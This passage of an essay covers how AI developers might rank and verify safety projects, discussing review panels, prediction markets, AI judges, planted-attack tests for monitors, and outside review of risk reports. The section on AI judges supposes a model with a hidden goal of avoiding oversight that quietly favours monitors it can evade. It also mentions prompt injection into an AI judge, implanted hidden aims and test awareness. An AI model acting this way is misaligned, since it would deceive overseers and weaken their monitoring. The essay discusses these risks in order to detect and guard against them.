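Two NIH officials, Lindner and Nakamura, argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that comparing scores with citations is a poor test of peer review. They point out that the NIH negotiates with applicants to fix the problems reviewers find, so a project with a mediocre score may do well because of the review. This is a good reason for an AI company to have proposals reviewed even if the scores are too noisy to rank them. For example, a reviewer might notice that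 a proposed monitor would miss attacks split across several agents, and the team could then fix the design.

NeurIPS papers followed a similar pattern. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 submissions seven years later and found no relation between review scores and citations among accepted papers. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores later got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. They also warned against treating agreement as proof of quality, since two committees that chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly but choose badly.

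Citations are a crude measure of research quality and an even worse measure of averted harm. Still, judging by most of the studies, panels can screen out weak proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones.

### Scores before and after the work

The studies of grants and papers can't show what would have happened to the ideas that reviewers rejected. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning ideas to 43 recruited researchers, who carried out one each. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers spent about 4,400 hours in total. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results, using nearly the same form that earlier reviewers had used for the ideas alone.

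| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored clearly higher than the others as written proposals, but lower than the others once people had tried them. With so few projects, that final difference could be chance, but chance does not easily explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more. For individual ideas, scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly related, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to end up among the less exciting ones.

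Only six of the 43 ideas were about safety, and much stronger models have replaced the one that wrote the AI ideas. The human experts also came up with their ideas for the study, so these may not have been their best. But the result matters for any company whose staff now draft proposals with AI. Expert reviewers overrated proposals that read well even though they had no stake in them, so a company that uses a panel to guard against proposers' ambition can still be misled by good writing.

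### Bets by employees

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a monitor passes its test by June and trades at 30 cents, the price implies about a 30% chance that it will pass by then. If the team's optimism pushes the price too high, other people can profit by selling, which in theory brings the price back down.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous third firm, which the paper's 2013 working version identifies as Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. Ford's market forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models, and its average squared error was 25% lower than that of Ford's own expert. With 13 weeks of data, though, there was about a one in ten chance of seeing such a gap by luck. The markets at Google and Koch were also more accurate than the forecasts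 experts had made when setting up the contracts.

Google's market is the most relevant because employees bet on whether the company would reach its own quarterly goals. Prices were too optimistic. Members of the team responsible for a goal and their friends made about 10% of the trades and were more likely than others to bet on success. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. They knew the company well but had less at stake in the project. Trading like theirs helped remove the bias over time.

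A secret safety project may have no group of outsiders who know enough to bet on it. Google left some goals out of its market because too few people could know about them. If only the eight people on a project know enough to bet, the market price just reflects the team's own opinion. Cowgill and Zitzewitz show that a small market can work. At Koch, 57 of the 58 hand-picked employees invited took part, and their forecasts were accurate from the start. But they mostly bet on commodity prices and the economy, outcomes they couldn't control and hadn't promised a manager they would deliver.

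Ford also ran a market on new ideas, such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car, but it did badly. Employees bet on whether each feature would interest enough people in a focus group. Features that divided the employees traded at middling prices but apparently never reached the required level of interest. Untried safety methods are probably more like these features than like weekly pickup truck sales.

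Traders at Google and in Ford's sales market improved because they repeatedly found out when their predictions were wrong. Traders betting on how much harm a monitor averted would not get that feedback, because nobody could ever settle the bet. An AI developer could run markets on test results instead, but it would have to cancel the bets on any project it didn't fund. If it funds one proposal in ten, traders should expect to earn nothing from most of their work studying proposals. Companies have had mixed results with such markets even on easier questions, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

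### Several judges who each direct some of the money

Committees usually average their members' scores, which favours projects that nobody dislikes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports organisations working on the long-term survival of sentient life, uses a different method, described in its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*. Several recommenders estimate how much each further dollar given to each applicant would be worth. The funders then state how much they value letting each recommender direct another dollar. A simulation calculates where the money would go, and everyone can discuss the result and change their figures.

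A simplified version with chips shows how this differs from averaging. Two recommenders, X and Y, judge the three proposals from the earlier example. They take turns giving out blocks of chips, and each gives the next block to the project they think would gain most from it. The values are invented.

| Proposal | X: first block | X: second block | Y: first block | Y: second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
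| A, monitoring | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B, model internals | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, training data | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

With two blocks to give, X funds A and Y funds B. Averaging the scores would have funded A and C, because X scores B so low. If there are two more blocks, X gives one to C. Y valued C's first block at 7 but values a second at only 3, so Y gives B its second block.

The method therefore accounts for diminishing returns, which a single score per proposal can't do. Recommenders could handle overlap the same way, by lowering the value they assign to a data filter once somebody has funded a monitor that stops the same attacks. The method also gives unusual ideas a chance of being funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that the results of its 2021 round, which had six recommenders and three funders, favoured projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects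 that all of them agreed on.

That preference can lead to funding overrated projects. If a project needs only one enthusiast out of six, its funding depends on the highest of six opinions, which is likely to be too optimistic because of the optimizer's curse. The proposer also has to persuade only one person. Funders can give less money to a recommender whose choices repeatedly disappoint, but for safety work they may wait years to find out. No known study has tested whether grants chosen this way do better than grants chosen by an ordinary committee.

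### Drawing lots

If reviewers can remove weak proposals but can't rank good ones, a funder could use a modified lottery, in which reviewers make a shortlist and the funder draws the winners at random. The essay *Research Funding* argues for this at the NIH, and Pier's team also suggested it. Fang and colleagues noted that the Health Research Council of New Zealand already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants programme.

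They gave no results from it. The case for lotteries still rests mainly on the failures of ranking, and it is unclear whether funders that draw lots get better research. A lottery would at least save reviewers' time and make lobbying pointless once a proposal is on the shortlist, though teams would lobby harder to get onto it.

An allocator loses more by drawing lots when the proposals' true values differ more. If the corrected estimates of 28 for A, 24 for B and 22.5 for C are right, drawing lots among all three loses about 3 units on average compared with choosing A. Drawing between B and C loses only 0.75 on average compared with choosing B. So an allocator should draw lots only between proposals whose estimates differ by less than reviewers usually disagree about a single proposal.

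### AI models as judges

A company with too few qualified reviewers might ask an AI model to rank proposals. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas whose results were known, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Without the extra training, the same model was right only about half the time.

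The researchers then gave 45 of the pairs, drawn from five topics including alignment, to 25 experts, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the AI system was right on 29. Choosing the most accurate expert for each topic in hindsight would have given 27. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, so a committee that studied the proposals properly might have done better. The hardest test used 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which the system couldn't have read about. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

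*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model that a company could run cheaply on its own machines. After training on about 10,600 pairs of ideas, the model picked the better one 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without such training. A version that also gave reasons for its choices scored 71%. However, the dataset left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the ones an allocator most needs help with.

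The training may be harder to copy than the model, because no AI company has thousands of finished safety projects with known outcomes, and none can measure the outcome that matters most. A model trained on published research could still help estimate the first term of the basic score, the probability that a method works in a test, but it would not have learned how much harm the method would avert. Stronger models released since these experiments may need less training, though a company would have to check that on its own kind of work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that AI judges vary a lot from task to task, and that AI reviews of papers give too much weight to technical correctness and too little to novelty.

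### Swaying an AI judge

Proposers will try to find out what the judge favours. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to the losing idea in each pair, and this hardly affected their system's accuracy. They also tested 289 features that might mislead the system, and it was robust to most of them. But for 34 features, such as how specialised an idea was, accuracy fell to about 61% when the feature pointed towards the wrong idea. A proposer who knew this could add specialised detail to a weak proposal.

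Those tests used descriptions that nobody had written to deceive the judge. An employee with access to the model could have it score twenty versions of a proposal and send the committee the one with the highest score. The optimizer's curse would then apply to the choice of wording, as it does to the choice of project. A proposer could also hide an instruction to the model in the document. The company can make both tricks harder by denying proposers access to the judging model and having someone else rewrite every proposal in a standard format, as Wen and colleagues did with their ideas.

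Using a model to judge safety work meant to restrain it creates a worse problem. Suppose a company asks its newest model to rank two monitors for itself. If the model had a hidden goal of avoiding oversight, it could favor the monitor it was able to evade. It wouldn't have to do so every time. Human reviewers disagree so much that a small, steady bias in the model's answers would look like ordinary noise.

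A company could test for this by showing the model each proposal twice, once as a plan to monitor the model itself and once as a plan to monitor someone else's model. If the ranking changes, the company should not use the model as a judge. An unchanged ranking could mean that the model is impartial or that it recognised the test. Using a competitor's model would avoid the direct conflict of interest but might require giving a rival details of the company's defences. An older model of the company's own, or a small one trained for the purpose like Mule and colleagues', seems a better compromise. No one is known to have measured how much this conflict of interest affects the ranking of safety proposals.

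### What suits an AI developer

An AI company has fewer proposals than the NIH, so three or four people can read all of them and compare them directly. It then matters less that one reviewer's 7 is another's 5. The reviewers should write down their estimates separately before they meet, because after the discussion the allocator can no longer use their agreement to judge how uncertain the estimates are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method suits a group of this size, especially if the safety projects overlap.

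The NIH can look for reviewers across a whole country, but secrecy limits an AI company's choice. At a small company, most of the people who understand a proposal will have proposals of their own in the same round or the next. They may mark down a competitor or go easy on a colleague who will soon be reviewing them. The company could bring in a few outsiders under confidentiality agreements, or at least bar people from judging in rounds where they are competing. If it can do neither, its reviewers are not much more neutral than the proposers. Because those reviewers also agree little with each other, the company then has reason to keep the proposer's estimate as one opinion among several.

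Prediction markets and trained AI judges are unsuitable for estimating how much harm a proposal would avert, because both depend on results that arrive too slowly. They are more useful for the parts of a proposal that the company can check within a few months, such as whether a pilot will work or how many chip-hours it will use. With a dozen qualified people, asking each of them for a probability would take less work than running a market and probably not be much worse.

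For the model-internals proposal, this means asking colleagues and perhaps an AI judge to estimate the chance of success (20%), and asking recommenders to estimate the harm averted (200 units) and state their assumptions about future models. The harm estimate will remain mostly a guess whoever supplies it. If the recommenders' guesses range from 50 to 400 units, the estimated benefit ranges from 10 to 80, and a more accurate estimate of the chance of success won't settle whether B should rank above A.

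## Checking what a safety project delivered

Nobody can say before the work starts whether a new method for interpreting a model's internals would prevent 50 units of harm or 400. After the company has paid for the work, it can check whether the method works, how much it cost and whether anyone uses it. These findings come too late for the original decision, but the company can use them to judge how far to trust the same team's next estimate.

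### Whether the safeguard was running

The easiest check is whether a finished safeguard is running everywhere its designers assumed it would. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with these filters in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap itself in its August 2026 risk report.

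Contractors are probably less likely than the public to want such a weapon, so the lapse may have done no harm. But estimates of a filter's benefit usually assume that it screens all traffic. Suppose a filter would avert 30 units of harm with full coverage, but a tenth of the traffic bypasses it. The lost benefit is 3 units if the danger is spread evenly across the traffic, and far more if dangerous users find the gap. An automatic test could send a forbidden request through every route once a week. It would cost very little, and anyone could read the result without understanding the science.

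### Writing the prediction down first

A team that looks back on its own project can usually find some measure on which it did well. The company can prevent this by fixing the measure, the date and the checker before the work begins. For the monitoring team in the earlier example, the record might look like this (all figures invented):

| Entry | What the team and the allocator agree before funding |
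|---|---|
| Measure | Planted attacks caught, out of 100, with at most one false alarm per 10,000 actions |
| Baseline | The present monitor catches 50 |
| Prediction | The new monitor will catch 80, and almost certainly at least 65 |
| Date | 30 June |
| Checker | An engineer from another team, who writes the attacks and keeps them secret |
| Cost | 20,000 chip-hours |

The limit on false alarms matters because a monitor could catch every attack by blocking every action. The team should get credit only for catches beyond the baseline. If the new monitor catches 68 attacks and the baseline is 50, the team has delivered 18 of the 30 extra catches it promised.

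The record also needs a rule for missing results. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. A similar choice could make a bad record look good, for example if a team abandons a third of its projects and reports only on the rest. A company could count each abandoned project as zero, though a team might then continue a hopeless project to delay the zero.

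A forecast about AI research shows why the measure has to be exact. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the forecast looks much too low. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, and its estimate covers progress from all causes, including some unrelated to AI. The evidence can therefore be read as showing that Greenblatt was badly wrong or that he was right, and an agreed measure would have ruled out one of those readings.

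### Correcting the next estimate

After a few projects, the allocator can compare what a team predicted with what it delivered. Suppose the monitoring team has finished four:

| Past project | Extra catches predicted | Extra catches delivered | Delivered ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |

On average the team delivered 0.6 of what it predicted. The allocator could multiply its next estimate by 0.6, but four projects are few, and one piece of bad luck would weigh heavily. It is safer to blend the team's average with the average for the whole company:

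correction factor = (n × team's average + k × company's average) ÷ (n + k)

In this formula, n is the number of projects the team has finished, and k is the number it needs to finish before its own record gets half the weight. The allocator should choose a larger k if results vary a lot from one project to the next, and a smaller k if some teams are consistently more optimistic than others. With a company average of 0.8 and k = 4, the monitoring team's factor is 0.7.

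Suppose the training-data team has also finished four projects and delivered everything it predicted. Its factor is 0.9. The model-internals team has no record, so the allocator uses the average for earlier attempts at untried methods, say 0.5.

| Proposal | Raw estimate | Correction factor | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitoring | 30 | 0.7 | 21 |
| B, model internals | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
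| C, training data | 25 | 0.9 | 22.5 |

The order is now the reverse of the raw ranking. Correcting the same estimates by shrinkage put A first, but that calculation assumed that each team's errors averaged out to zero, and team A's record shows that its errors don't. The allocator shouldn't apply the full shrinkage on top of these factors, because that would correct for the optimizer's curse twice. Past projects got funded partly because their estimates were high, so the shortfall in the record already includes the curse.

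A more serious weakness of the factors is that the record covers attacks caught in a test, while the estimates of 30, 40 and 25 are estimates of harm. A team could predict perfectly how many attacks it would catch and still believe that sabotage is twice as dangerous as it is.

Teams can also work around the correction. A team with a low factor can cancel it out once by doubling its next estimate, and its record will suffer only when the results come in. A team could also start again under a new name, which is a reason to keep records by person rather than by team. Records also build up slowly. A team that completes two projects a year needs two years to accumulate four entries, and OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. No AI developer seems to have published a record of this kind for its safety projects.

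### Tests with a known answer

A checker can score a detection tool precisely when someone already knows what the tool should find. For monitors, the checker can plant attacks and see which ones the monitor catches. To test a tool meant to uncover a model's hidden aims, researchers first have to train a model to have a hidden aim. In a blind exercise Anthropic held in 2025, teams looked for an objective that its researchers had trained into a model.

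*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent questions a model over several turns, using tools the researchers provide, and then predicts which behaviour was implanted. Running the agent with and without a tool shows how much the tool helps.

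This is close to the test that the model-internals proposal needs, and the results give its team reason for caution. The agent did best when the researchers combined supporting software with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Even when a tool pointed to the right behaviour, the agent sometimes failed to make good use of it. Team B could therefore report truthfully that its method finds the hidden aim, while the company's auditors might still catch no more than before. The record should specify the auditors' success rate as the measure.

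Even 56 models make a fairly small test. Suppose the agent finds the behaviour in 28 models without a new tool and in 34 with it, including nine where it succeeded only with the tool, but it also missed three that it had found without the tool. A useless tool would do at least that well about 7% of the time. There are four models for each behaviour on average, so the nine models gained might involve only three behaviours, which would make the evidence weaker.

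Researchers deliberately trained these behaviours into the model. An aim that arose by accident during ordinary training might leave different traces, or the model might be better at hiding it. Nobody can measure that difference directly, because there is no known answer to check against when an aim is accidental.

### From a test result to averted harm

A test can show that a tool works on the cases tried, but it seldom shows how much harm the tool averted. For a monitor, leaving out attempts that some other safeguard would have stopped:

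harm averted = number of real attempts × share stopped × harm per attempt

Testing a monitor with planted attacks measures only the share of attacks it stops. If the monitor catches 68 of 100 planted attacks, the true share for attacks of that kind is probably between 59% and 77%. Planting 1,000 attacks would narrow the range to about 65–71%. But if the company thinks its agents might make anywhere from one to twenty serious attempts a year, its estimate of averted harm still has a twentyfold range, and the larger test hardly improves it. The test may also leave out methods used in real attacks. If half of all real attempts used a method the testers had never thought of, and the monitor missed all of those, it would stop 34% of attempts instead of 68%.

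A company can estimate a project's benefit better when the harms it prevents are small and frequent. Anthropic's monitoring blocked about 21,000 agent actions in August 2026. Suppose engineers examined a random 200 of them and judged that 10 would have done real damage (an invented result). They could then estimate that about 1,000 of the actions blocked that month would have done damage, with a likely range of 500 to 1,900. This check would take a few engineers perhaps a week, and it would measure the benefit much better than the number of blocks does. Engineers would still learn little about catastrophes from it, because a sample of 200 ordinary mistakes is unlikely to contain anything like one.

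### Scores that rise without the project

Some safety scores improve whether or not a safety team does anything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow a model's general ability. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Their method for chat models had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
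2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This gave each model one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two orders agreed.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

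correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place. The squared rank differences sum to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 79% between general ability and scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversation questions that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the correlation was 62%. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general ability more closely than a typical test of general ability did. MT-Bench scores also had an 80% correlation with training compute, so a developer could have raised the score by training a bigger model.

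A safety score can reflect a real improvement even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models cause fewer accidents, users are safer. But the company would have had that benefit without the safety project, so the project shouldn't get credit for it. Suppose a data-filtering team promises to raise a safety score from 60 to 70, and the next model scores 70. If the trend among earlier models predicted 68 for a model of that ability, the filter probably added 2 points, not 10. Training two small models, one with the filter and one without, would measure the filter's effect more directly.

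Ren and colleagues point out that choosing a benchmark that correlates weakly with capability doesn't solve the problem either, because a test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. They also found it hard to tell in advance which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, and they recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation.

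The study's percentages are out of date because it used models from the Llama 3 generation, and a test that separated those models may not separate current ones. The method still applies, and a company that had kept the scores could run it on its own recent models in an afternoon. Developers now also worry that models behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A score could then rise because the model had become better at detecting tests, and comparing the score with a capability trend would not distinguish this from a real improvement in behaviour.

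### Reviewing a company's account of itself

Anthropic judges all of its safety measures together in its risk reports. In the August report, its case about misalignment consists of eight claims. Some are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong capabilities that nobody has noticed. Others are about safeguards, for example that something would probably limit the damage if a model tried to cause a catastrophe inside the company. This structure could help an allocator, who can imagine removing the monitor and check which claims would still hold. According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced something similar in 2026 called safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

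Companies write these documents about themselves, so the checking falls to outsiders, mostly METR. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but because of evidence beyond Anthropic's, including its own tests of the model. With Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A checker inside a company should likewise judge a project's result separately from the team's evidence for it. If a monitor is excellent but its team tested it badly, the company should keep the monitor and put less trust in the team's next estimate.

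The dispute over the August report was about wording. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup its research got from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

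METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

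Anthropic's statement may well have been literally true. A safety team can also make a true but misleading claim by reporting that its monitor "exceeded the target" when it caught 66 attacks against a target of 65. An allocator who asks for the figure and its range, and ignores the comparison with the target, will be harder to mislead.

METR's own measurement shows how much uncertainty remains even after a thorough check. From August to October 2026 it had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally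 well. A reviewer trying to measure averted harm would have much less evidence than METR, which could at least track capability through benchmark scores.

Outside review is also slow. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its two reviews on 20 October and 5 November. A company that reassesses its compute every quarter, as OpenAI reportedly has done, would have made its next round of decisions before either review came out.

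Self-assessments still have some value without a reviewer. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports, but that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. His approval assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst, which readers can't verify.

### Who picks, pays and can silence the checker

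Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts see this as a threat to the reviewers' independence. A company can avoid a reviewer who has embarrassed it by choosing a different one next time. The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside a company when the head of a safety team picks the colleague who will test the team's monitor.

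Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. But AI companies give it free access to models, which METR says it also uses for its research and engineering. This makes METR much less dependent on developers than a fee would, but its work would be harder if several of them withdrew access at once.

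What a company can do to an unwelcome finding has varied from one METR review of Anthropic to the next:

| Review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Internal data, and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |
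| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Require narrowly defined redactions, with no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices |

Anthropic didn't use its powers in the first case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company had a veto, made no redactions and changed none of their conclusions. In the second case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe where the gaps were. Readers therefore know METR's main conclusions but mostly have to trust METR about the evidence for them.

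Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the causes of a research speedup, but it applies much less to the results of safety projects. A rival learns almost nothing useful from hearing that a monitor caught 68 of 100 planted attacks, although information about the 32 it missed could help an attacker.

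One partial remedy is to let the reviewer judge the redactions. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal stress-testing team all the text it had removed and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR admitted at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

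The embedded team has more protection. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. They may publicly question a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it hides. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Shortly before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

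Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may grow reluctant to embarrass them, but are also far more likely to hear that a filter isn't running. The second effect probably matters more for ranking safety proposals. Redactions don't matter for this purpose, because whoever allocates the resources works for the company and can read everything. But evaluators have so far assessed the risk from whole systems, and none is known to have compared a single safety project's results with what its team promised. METR came closest in October 2026, when it reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported gaps in it.

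Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI that month may have made employees more cautious. The Associated Press reported that the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what OpenAI called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

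Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an engineer who knows that a monitor has a blind spot may now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator. In the same week, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. That would help only if employees also had a written list of what they may discuss, so that they don't have to guess which answers might get them fired.
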